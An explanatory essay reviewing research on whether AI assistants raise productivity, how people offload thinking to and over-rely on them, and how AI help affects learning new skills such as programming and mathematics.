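If people really save hours every week, the savings might eventually appear in pay, working hours or profits. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched workers' reports of chatbot use with official records of their pay and hours. Workers reported saving time, but the records showed no clear change in pay or hours.

The Danish records show that reported savings had not turned into higher pay or shorter hours, but this doesn't prove that the savings were imaginary. Our programmer is paid the same for her 40 hours whether she uses the spare 6.7 to finish a sixth change, write ten drafts or take longer lunches. Wages also respond slowly, and the workers were using chatbots, which do less than today's agents.

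Evidence from firms is similar but weaker. The essay on adoption and productivity cites a February 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives, in which more than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. These figures are also estimates, and a firm where a few people occasionally use a chatbot would see little effect.

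Reported savings are also unstable. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, covered in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, although the tools improved. Developers may have grown used to the tools or started counting the time they spend correcting AI output, or Atlassian may have surveyed different people.

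### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most important evidence that AI's gains don't disappear before delivery comes from Anthropic, which makes AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how good the company's models are rather than how much code its staff write, which puts the measurement near the end of the process from coding to delivery. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

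The measure behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

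METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models is not the explanation, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

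Bottlenecks seem to operate at Anthropic as well. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling of overall progress to estimate how much faster the researchers are working. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through bigger training runs as well as better methods, so if training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress on methods rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find, and Cotra's rough guess is that doubling overall progress currently takes a tenfold gain in labour.

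Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the computing power for experiments was probably not fixed, since a company has good reason to buy more of it when its researchers become faster. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling both doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. On this view AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. One could reply that AI also deserves some credit for the extra computing power, if the company bought it because its researchers had become faster.

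The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to reason step by step. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which could be the same improvement in training arriving a year later. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits that account, and METR itself says non-AI factors played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Its reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause are redacted.

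## Cognitive offloading and overreliance

Many times a day, people who use AI assistants decide whether to hand over a piece of thinking and whether to check the result. The assistant's effect on their own abilities depends on these decisions, whatever it adds to their team's output. They get less practice when they hand work over, and they let mistakes through when they don't check it.

### Handing the work over

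Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, explain the decision to offload by metacognition, meaning people's judgements about their own thinking. Someone deciding whether to write down a phone number guesses, often without noticing, how likely she is to remember it and how far she can trust the note. She writes it down if the added reliability seems worth the effort, but her guesses may be wrong.

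Much can depend on a programmer's guess about whether a fix will work. Suppose she could fix a bug by hand in 30 minutes and expects to get it right nine times in ten. Asking the assistant takes 5 minutes, and she expects it to succeed eight times in ten. A failed fix takes an hour to repair either way.

by hand: 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 36 minutes

with the assistant: 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 minutes

So she asks the assistant. But if it actually succeeds only four times in ten on her old, tangled project, the expected time is 5 + 0.6 × 60 = 41 minutes, and she should have done the job herself. Neither calculation includes the benefit of practice. Spending half an hour on this bug might make the next one easier, but she would see that benefit only later and may never connect it with today's choice.

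People are often bad at deciding when to delegate to AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reviews experiments on delegation, including one by Fügener and colleagues in which AI systems passed the right cases to humans, while humans misjudged what they knew and delegated poorly. Learners who practise with support also tend to overestimate how well they will do without it, according to research summarized in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), partly because they mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding.

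Small disincentives also change people's behaviour. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on reminders when setting them took slightly more physical effort or using them earned fewer points. Yao reports that, in 1.8 million prompts analysed by Wang and Lee, users who could see what their use cost switched from letting the model search for a solution to giving it detailed instructions.

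Offloading is often the right choice, because it frees attention for other things and can even improve people's memory for new material. The choice depends on whether they need to be good at the part they hand over. Our programmer loses little if the assistant writes a configuration file that she needs once a year. She may lose more if it diagnoses all her bugs, because she will need to do that herself when it gets one wrong. Similarly, a cook who asks an assistant to divide three quarters by two fifths only needs the answer, but a pupil with the same question as homework needs practice at working it out.

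### Checking what comes back

People tend not to check externally stored information closely. In the experiments reported in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers tampered with participants' stored information. Participants rarely noticed, and they often came to remember inserted information as genuine.

People check more when something looks wrong to them. Yao cites a study in which physicians reflected more critically when a system's output conflicted with their own assessment, and more shallowly when it agreed. This habit is reasonable, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the physician and the system both make.

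Researchers can turn overreliance into a rate, along with its opposite, under-reliance, if they know which answers were wrong:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. The table compares three invented users. The first accepts every answer. The second spends two minutes checking each answer and catches half the errors. The third does no checking, but redoes by hand any answer that looks odd, spending 20 minutes on each. The redone answers include half the errors and nine answers that were right.

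| User | Overreliance | Under-reliance | Errors left | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 10 | None |
| Checks every answer | 50% | 0% | 5 | 200 minutes |
| Redoes odd-looking answers | 50% | 10% | 5 | 280 minutes |

A log of accepted answers would hardly distinguish the user who checks from the one who doesn't, since the first accepts 95 and the second accepts 100. It also can't record that the user who redoes odd-looking answers spends 180 minutes replacing correct work.

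Checking isn't always worth the time. The user who checks every answer spends 200 minutes to catch five errors, or 40 minutes per error. This pays off only if an uncaught error costs more than 40 minutes to put right. In general, checking is worthwhile when:

(1 − a) × c × L > t

Checking an answer is worth doing when (1 − a)cL > t, where a is the share of answers that are right, c is the share of errors a check would catch, L is the time lost to an uncaught error, and t is the time a check takes. If the assistant improves until 99 answers in 100 are right, an uncaught error has to waste 400 minutes before the same check is worth doing. A user might then sensibly stop checking small things. Her overreliance would rise to 100%, but she would be left with one error instead of five. A high rate therefore doesn't prove that people are being foolish, although a single error on a payment page can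 easily waste more than 400 minutes.

The share of errors she catches also depends on how well she knows the work, so the two decisions are connected. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automating routine cases leaves people to handle the exceptions without the practice they need. If our programmer hands over all her diagnosis and loses skill at it, her checks will catch fewer errors. Each check will then be less useful to her, and she may check less often.

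### An assistant that is wrong half the time

Researchers can measure overreliance directly by making the assistant wrong on purpose. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

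In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, 121 of them without AI. The other 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could choose whether to use. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short, confident explanation.

Participants consulted the AI on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI got 45.8% of questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong, including questions on which they didn't consult it.

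The 79.8% overstates the damage, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without the AI. Wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 14 points, but people consulted the AI on only 53% of the questions where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the other questions, accuracy fell by about 27 points on those where people did consult it. By this rough calculation, in about a third of the cases where people followed a wrong answer, they would have answered correctly without the AI.

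This also explains an odd result. People's accuracy averaged about 51% across the questions with right and wrong AI answers, so an assistant that was wrong half the time still made them slightly more accurate than people working alone. Their average confidence was 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, so confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether time pressure, or rewards and feedback, made a difference. In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

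| Group | Overreliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with AI | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% |

Under the time limit, people followed fewer right answers, perhaps because some ran out of time, but they didn't follow more wrong ones. Pay and feedback made people noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The same people got both pay and feedback, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

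The improvement is also smaller than it looks, because pay and feedback raised accuracy without AI too, from 42% to 64% on a single question that each person answered alone. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 31% without pay and feedback and 46% with them. Wrong AI answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without pay and feedback and 19 points with them. These estimates are too uncertain to show which loss was larger, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced it.

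Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people use the tool but keep thinking. When the AI was wrong, they counted following its answer as surrender and overriding it with a correct one as offloading. By this count, 73.2% of the cases across all three experiments were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the question wrong.

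The experiments show what people answered but not how they reached the answer. Somebody who worked on the puzzle for a minute, made the tempting mistake and then found that the AI agreed would count as having surrendered. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a confident wrong answer misleads people, but weaker evidence that they had stopped thinking. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test or enjoyed effortful thinking followed them less often.

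The puzzles were also chosen to be tempting, the stakes were at most small sums of money, and participants had no reason to expect the assistant to be wrong half the time. Someone who used such a tool for a month would probably learn to distrust it, but an assistant that is wrong once in fifty answers gives people far fewer chances to learn.

### What workers say about their own thinking

Surveys cover real work but lack this control. Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described up to three real tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They reported doing so in 59% of the 936 usable examples.

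People's confidence that AI could do the task in question was the strongest predictor of whether they reported critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds of reporting it, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to judge the AI's output, were more likely to report critical thinking. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the analysis took account of people's confidence about the task.

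Their reasons for not thinking critically were mostly practical. Of the 319, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 thought the task too trivial, and 44 were short of time. One sales representative had little time to ponder the results because missing a daily quota could mean losing the job. Another 58 described difficulty in inspecting the answers, for example because they didn't know the subject. A pharmacist, by contrast, double-checked her professional records because a mistake could get her suspended. Most of these people seem to be weighing, at least roughly, the consequences of an error against the time a check takes.

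In most examples, people said thinking critically took less effort with AI. The share was 79% for understanding and summarizing information, but only 55% for evaluating quality. Lee and colleagues conclude that effort is moving from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it.

The survey can't show that trust makes people think less. Suppose our programmer asks AI to fix the grammar in an email. It has always done this well, so she trusts it, and for the same reason she doesn't check its work. Both may be justified. Checking could also affect trust, since people who check carefully find more errors and lose confidence.

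The survey relied on self-reports, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that participants sometimes confused working less hard with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the result. Nobody checked whether the AI's output in the 936 examples was right, so the survey can't provide an overreliance rate. It also didn't test anyone's ability to think critically, so it isn't evidence that this ability had declined.

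In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) reports from surveys and interviews with 666 people that those who used AI tools more often had weaker critical thinking skills. Gerlich describes cognitive offloading as a mediator, meaning that AI use leads to offloading, which in turn leads to weaker thinking.

A mediation analysis can show that the numbers fit this chain, but with everything measured at about the same time, they may fit other chains equally well. People who find reasoning hard may offload more and so use more AI. Age could also produce part of the pattern, because the younger participants relied on AI more and scored lower. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test the same people before and after they took up AI, or assign its use at random. (Gerlich also corrected an error in one of the paper's tables in September 2025.)

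### Showing people how they use the assistant

If the problem starts with poor decisions, designers could try to improve them, including the decision to check the AI's output. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making users wait before they saw the AI's output reduced overreliance more than showing them simple explanations did.

Maier and colleagues studied the decision to hand work over to AI. In their August 2026 online experiment, 704 adults in the UK solved ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each, and then took a six-question test without AI. Some practised alone, while the rest had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if asked. The researchers built the assistant to get the numbers right, so the experiment tested offloading rather than the ability to catch errors.

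After each problem, one group saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their own practice, and something to notice on later problems. The messages didn't tell them to ask for less help. A second group earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. A third group got both the messages and the points, and a fourth had the assistant with neither.

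| Group | Problems where they asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and messages | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, messages and points | 10% | 64% |

Among people with an assistant, those who saw the messages had about half the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). They also had higher odds of getting a test question right (odds ratio 1.51, 95% interval 0.98 to 2.33). They scored roughly 65%, against 60% for those who didn't see the messages, a difference of about a third of a question out of six. The points scheme had no clear effect on either outcome, though people on it used the assistant less overall.

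About 38% of people who saw the messages asked for at least one answer, almost the same share as with the assistant alone. But after getting one full answer, they asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without the messages. The messages seem to have interrupted a run of requests before it became a habit.

The evidence is fairly weak. Maier and colleagues predicted the direction of each effect in advance and used one-sided tests, which require less evidence. With two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was also little harm to repair, since people with the plain assistant scored only three points below those with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One likely reason is that the assistant didn't volunteer answers. Fewer than 40% of people with the plain assistant asked for one,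 whereas in Liu's trials, which did find harm, 61% said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

It is also unclear why the messages worked. In Risko and Gilbert's theory, people offload badly because they misjudge themselves, so better self-knowledge should improve their choices. But participants who saw the messages were no better at predicting their test scores or at knowing which of their answers were right. The messages may have worked only because participants felt watched.

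Maier and colleagues suggest that ordinary assistants could offer such feedback without refusing requests. For example, after solving a student's fifth integral of the week, an assistant might point out which step the student hasn't practised. It is uncertain whether this would change behaviour outside a study. Participants with an assistant knew from the start that they would be tested without it, so the messages reminded them of a goal they already had. The programmer, who has a deadline but no test, may not have that goal.

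## Learning a new skill with AI help

People who give familiar work to an AI assistant miss some practice at skills they already have. The risk is greater for beginners, because people mostly learn a skill by doing the work.

### What practice consists of

Suppose our programmer needs to learn Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once, such as downloading a hundred files without waiting for each to arrive before requesting the next. Some functions run only if she writes the word "await" in front of them. In her first attempt she leaves it out and gets a warning that something "was never awaited". She doesn't know what that means, so she rereads the line, looks through the documentation and works out that calling the function prepared the job without starting it. She adds the missing word and the program works.

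She made an attempt using what she thought she knew, and the error she hit showed her that some of it was wrong. Diagnosing the error gave her a better idea of how Trio works, and correcting it confirmed that idea.

An assistant can remove some or all of these steps, depending on what she asks for. If she asks for the finished code, she makes no attempt, so she has no error to learn from. If she writes the code herself but pastes the warning into a chat window, she keeps the attempt and the error but skips the diagnosis. If she asks what "await" does and then writes the code, she keeps all four steps.

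Some of a learner's effort teaches her nothing useful. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) draws on a theory of learning that distinguishes the difficulty of the subject itself from incidental difficulty, such as a badly configured editor. Experts use tools to remove the incidental kind. Beginners often can't tell the two apart, and an assistant that writes the whole function removes both.

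### Fifty-two developers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), who worked through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested this with Trio itself in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers. All of them wrote Python at least weekly, had tried AI coding tools and had never used Trio. The researchers randomly assigned half to work with a chat assistant and half without one. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web.

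Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had access to the participant's code and could write a complete, correct answer to either task. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat $150. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs.

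The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the true averages may be slightly closer together. Cohen's d was 0.738, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 by a rough calculation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the assistant reduced learning, but the loss could be anywhere from small to very large.

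The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). This comparison slightly understates how much the assistant helped, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI finished clearly faster (d = 1.11). Recordings showed that several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text, so Shen and Tamkin added hints on these points before the main experiment. Some of the time saved in the pilot therefore probably came from avoiding problems that a few lines of instructions could also prevent.

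The quiz gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on those about reading code. This fits the idea that people learn from errors. The median participant without AI hit three errors while working, and the median participant with AI hit one. People without AI also more often ran into errors specific to Trio, including a missing "await", and the quiz tested those concepts. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown in advance, so the explanation is plausible rather than tested.

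### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the code and used it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
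| Asked for the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who worked without AI. These scores do not establish that the assistant does no harm to people who ask it for explanations.

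But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the patterns may reflect differences between the people. Someone who already understands programs that do several things at once will find it easier to ask a good question about Trio, and would probably also do better on the quiz. Poor understanding may also have led some participants to keep asking the AI to fix their code, rather than the reverse. The groups are also tiny. The 86% row has only two people, and if both scored 86%, changing one score to 39% would lower the average to about 62%.

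In the recordings, nine people pasted the assistant's code into their program and nine others typed it out by hand. Those who typed it were slower but scored no better, which rules out retyping as a simple remedy. Retyping code takes effort but doesn't require trying to solve the problem.

### How much the quiz can tell us

The blog post *Opinionated Read* objects that a quiz taken minutes after the task measures immediate recall and is weak evidence of what people would remember a week later or could do with Trio at work. The objection is fair, although the quiz also asked people to find bugs. A delayed test could have shown a bigger gap if struggling with errors makes learning last longer, or a smaller one if both groups soon forgot most of what they had learned.

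The post also claims that the least experienced programmers worked much faster with AI and learned just as much. Only four participants had one to three years of experience, two in each group, which is too few to support that claim.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. Several people in the AI group said they wished they had paid more attention to the library or the explanations, and one said the assistant had made them feel lazy. An employee who expected to use Trio for the next year might have read more carefully, or might have read less because of a deadline.

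Goedecke points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that GPT-4o was already an old model when Shen and Tamkin's paper appeared. This probably matters little for the quiz result, since GPT-4o could already solve both tasks and a stronger model would have produced much the same code. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, though it compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The tool's age matters more for speed, because an agent that edits the files itself leaves nothing to paste or type. Shen and Tamkin expect such an agent to save more time and reduce learning further.

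Goedecke calculates that AI users were 25% faster if one leaves out those who spent their time retyping code. He also argues that people who learn less from each task could still learn more overall, if AI lets them do more tasks. If they learn 75% as much per task, they need to do at least a third more tasks to keep up:

total learning compared with no AI = learning per task × number of tasks = 0.75 × 1.33 = 1

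In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group scored about 75% as high on the quiz as the group without AI and worked about 9% faster, so it learned roughly 80% as much per hour. This is a loose estimate, because some quiz answers come from guessing or from already knowing Python. The argument also assumes that learning adds up from task to task. Our programmer could hand over fifty Trio tasks and never find out what "await" does, but she might get to know many more parts of her company's software.

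### The same question with an agent

In their web-game experiment with a coding agent, Balepur and colleagues also had each student answer questions about their own program without looking at the code. The questions covered which functions the program contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. Students who had used the agent scored much lower than those who had written the code themselves with a restricted chatbot (d above 0.80).

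These questions tested whether people knew their own program, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere. The difference matters less for beginners, who have to understand their first web page to learn how web pages work.

When everyone had to extend their games without the agent, its former users did about as well as the others because they started from better programs. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. In questionnaires, the agent users recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent.

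Reviewing the agent's edits seemed to help a little. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through unread by sending the next prompt. But the reviewers had also scored higher on a web-programming test before they started (71% against 60%), so some of the gap was there beforehand. The reviewers still averaged less than the students who wrote their own code.

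### A thousand pupils and two chatbots

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

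The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups for the practice part. The first group had only their notes and textbook. The second also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, which would give the answer to anyone who asked. The third had a tutor that looked the same but had different hidden instructions. For each problem, teachers had supplied the solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The instructions told GPT-4 to ask what the pupil had tried so far and to give hints, but never the full solution.

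The table adds the estimated effect of each tool to the average of the classes without AI.

| Condition | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

On practice problems, pupils who used the open chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those who used the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the guided-tutor group scored about the same.

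The 17% is relative; the absolute loss was 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 points. Cohen's d is about 0.2, much smaller than in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. This is still a real loss for pupils who had just spent a lesson practising the kinds of problem on the exam.

The chatbot may have harmed pupils' learning because they copied its answers, rather than because it taught them mistakes. It did make many mistakes. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests whether the problems it got wrong led to worse results on the matching exam questions. Logical errors lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the exam. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although pupils who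 were following the working should have caught more of them. Both results suggest that many pupils were copying, and their most common message was some form of "What is the answer?" If copying caused the harm, a chatbot that was always right would have raised practice scores further without protecting exam scores.

Pupils with the guided tutor sent more messages, spent 13% more time with the tool and increasingly offered their own attempts. The two tools differed both in accuracy and in whether they gave answers away, so the experiment can't fully separate those causes. The error analysis makes giving answers away the more likely one.

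Pupils who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than classmates with a textbook, though they believed they had. Pupils who used the open chatbot did not notice that they had done worse. A teacher who judged either tool by the practice scores, or by asking the pupils, would have reached the wrong conclusion.

### Consultants who could do more and knew no more

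AI can also leave people with about as much knowledge as they would have had without it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave data science tasks to consultants at the consulting firm BCG, most of whom couldn't program. They randomly assigned some consultants to train for 20 minutes with ChatGPT, and let them use it on the tasks. The others trained for 20 minutes with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar resources. Each consultant did two tasks, drawn from coding, statistics and prediction, and had 90 minutes for each. The tasks were too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone.

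The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than the group without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. Consultants who already had some coding skill did as well as BCG's data scientists on coding and statistics. Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no detectable difference between the two groups. The ChatGPT group was worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

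Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while they have it on. But they did not find that ChatGPT harmed learning. The comparison group, which struggled with the tasks using public websites, didn't know more afterward either. Three hours may be too short for anyone to learn much data science.

The paper's abstract gives a sample of 573 consultants, but its introduction describes a trial of 986, of whom 487 submitted work. Because about half the participants submitted nothing, those who did submit work may differ between the groups, even if assignment was random.

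### Explaining the code before using it

A designer could also let the assistant write all the code but make the learner explain it. Sankaranarayanan tested this with 78 beginners, who were students or recent graduates of coding courses. They had 90 minutes to build a web page for choosing university courses in React, a popular toolkit they hadn't used professionally. He randomly assigned them to three groups of 26. One group worked without AI, and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Cursor editor without restrictions. The third had the same assistant, but a pop-up blocked its code until the learner explained how it worked. A second AI model graded each explanation from 1 to 5, and learners who scored below 3 got guiding questions and tried again.

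Afterwards he switched off the AI for everyone, planted a bug in each person's program and gave them 30 minutes to find and fix it. He made the bug by removing the word "await" and the code that undoes a failed enrolment, so courses seemed to have been added but vanished when the user refreshed the page.

| Group | Score on automatic tests of the program | Minutes to build | Failed to fix the bug |
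|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 | 30.8% (8 of 26) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 | 76.9% (20 of 26) |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 | 38.5% (10 of 26) |

Requiring explanations halved the failure rate, and learners still finished much sooner than people without AI. The difference in failure rate between the two AI groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample was small, so the confidence interval is wide, from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

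However, the experiment probably overstates how well explaining works in general. The pop-up window always asked how the code handled "state updates", which means keeping what the page shows in step with the stored data. The planted bug broke that process, so the learners had already practised the topic of the test. One of the sample answers used to set the passing grade even explains what "await" does in this program. In this group, 64% of those who fixed the bug said they knew where to look only because of the pop-up. To find out whether the explanations gave learners a broader understanding, Sankaranarayanan would need to plant a kind of bug the window had never asked about.

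The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable. By one of his measures, that group had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so their programs were presumably smaller, which would have made a bug easier to find.

Six people with unrestricted AI also fixed the bug. They had asked the assistant for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times among those who failed. Shen and Tamkin's recordings had the same pattern and the same weakness, because learners in both studies chose whether to ask.

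### Years of practice on Codeforces

These experiments all lasted hours, or a few lessons at most. Yao's study covers eight years, but it had no control over who used AI. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete in rated contests, and it can't stop them from using AI. Yao linked some of the users to two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person: the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils.

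Nobody recorded who used AI, so Yao inferred it from three habits that would result from submitting an assistant's code: solving more problems on the first try, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Among users without a link to the supervised contests, those who showed these habits more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had reached the supervised contests. Among those who started in the AI era and reached ICPC, users who moved further toward these habits tended to have higher team scores.

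Yao interprets the data to mean that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that the supervised qualifying rounds mostly admit the second kind. The data are also consistent with explanations that don't involve AI. Someone who picks easy problems will solve most of them on the first try but improve slowly. A contestant who is getting better needs fewer attempts, so among the best competitors the trace may simply be a sign of improvement. The shift in habits also doesn't line up neatly with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and the evidence that the ICPC teams gained is borderline (p = 0.055).

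### Help that leaves the practice in place

The best evidence that AI help can preserve learning comes from experiments in which the researchers chose the kind of help people got. Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor gave hints but withheld solutions, and its users did about as well on the exam as pupils without AI. Balepur and colleagues' restricted chatbot explained syntax but left the programming to the student, who then understood the program better than agent users did. Sankaranarayanan's explanation window gave people the answer and then made them work on it. All three made learners do some of the thinking, which is a better guide to learning than whether the AI wrote any code.

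Hints can also teach people things they wouldn't otherwise have learned. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ reliably from gains from ChatGPT's. This is consistent with the Turkish experiment, where the pupils without AI had textbooks and notes, which are harder for an AI tutor to improve on than no help.

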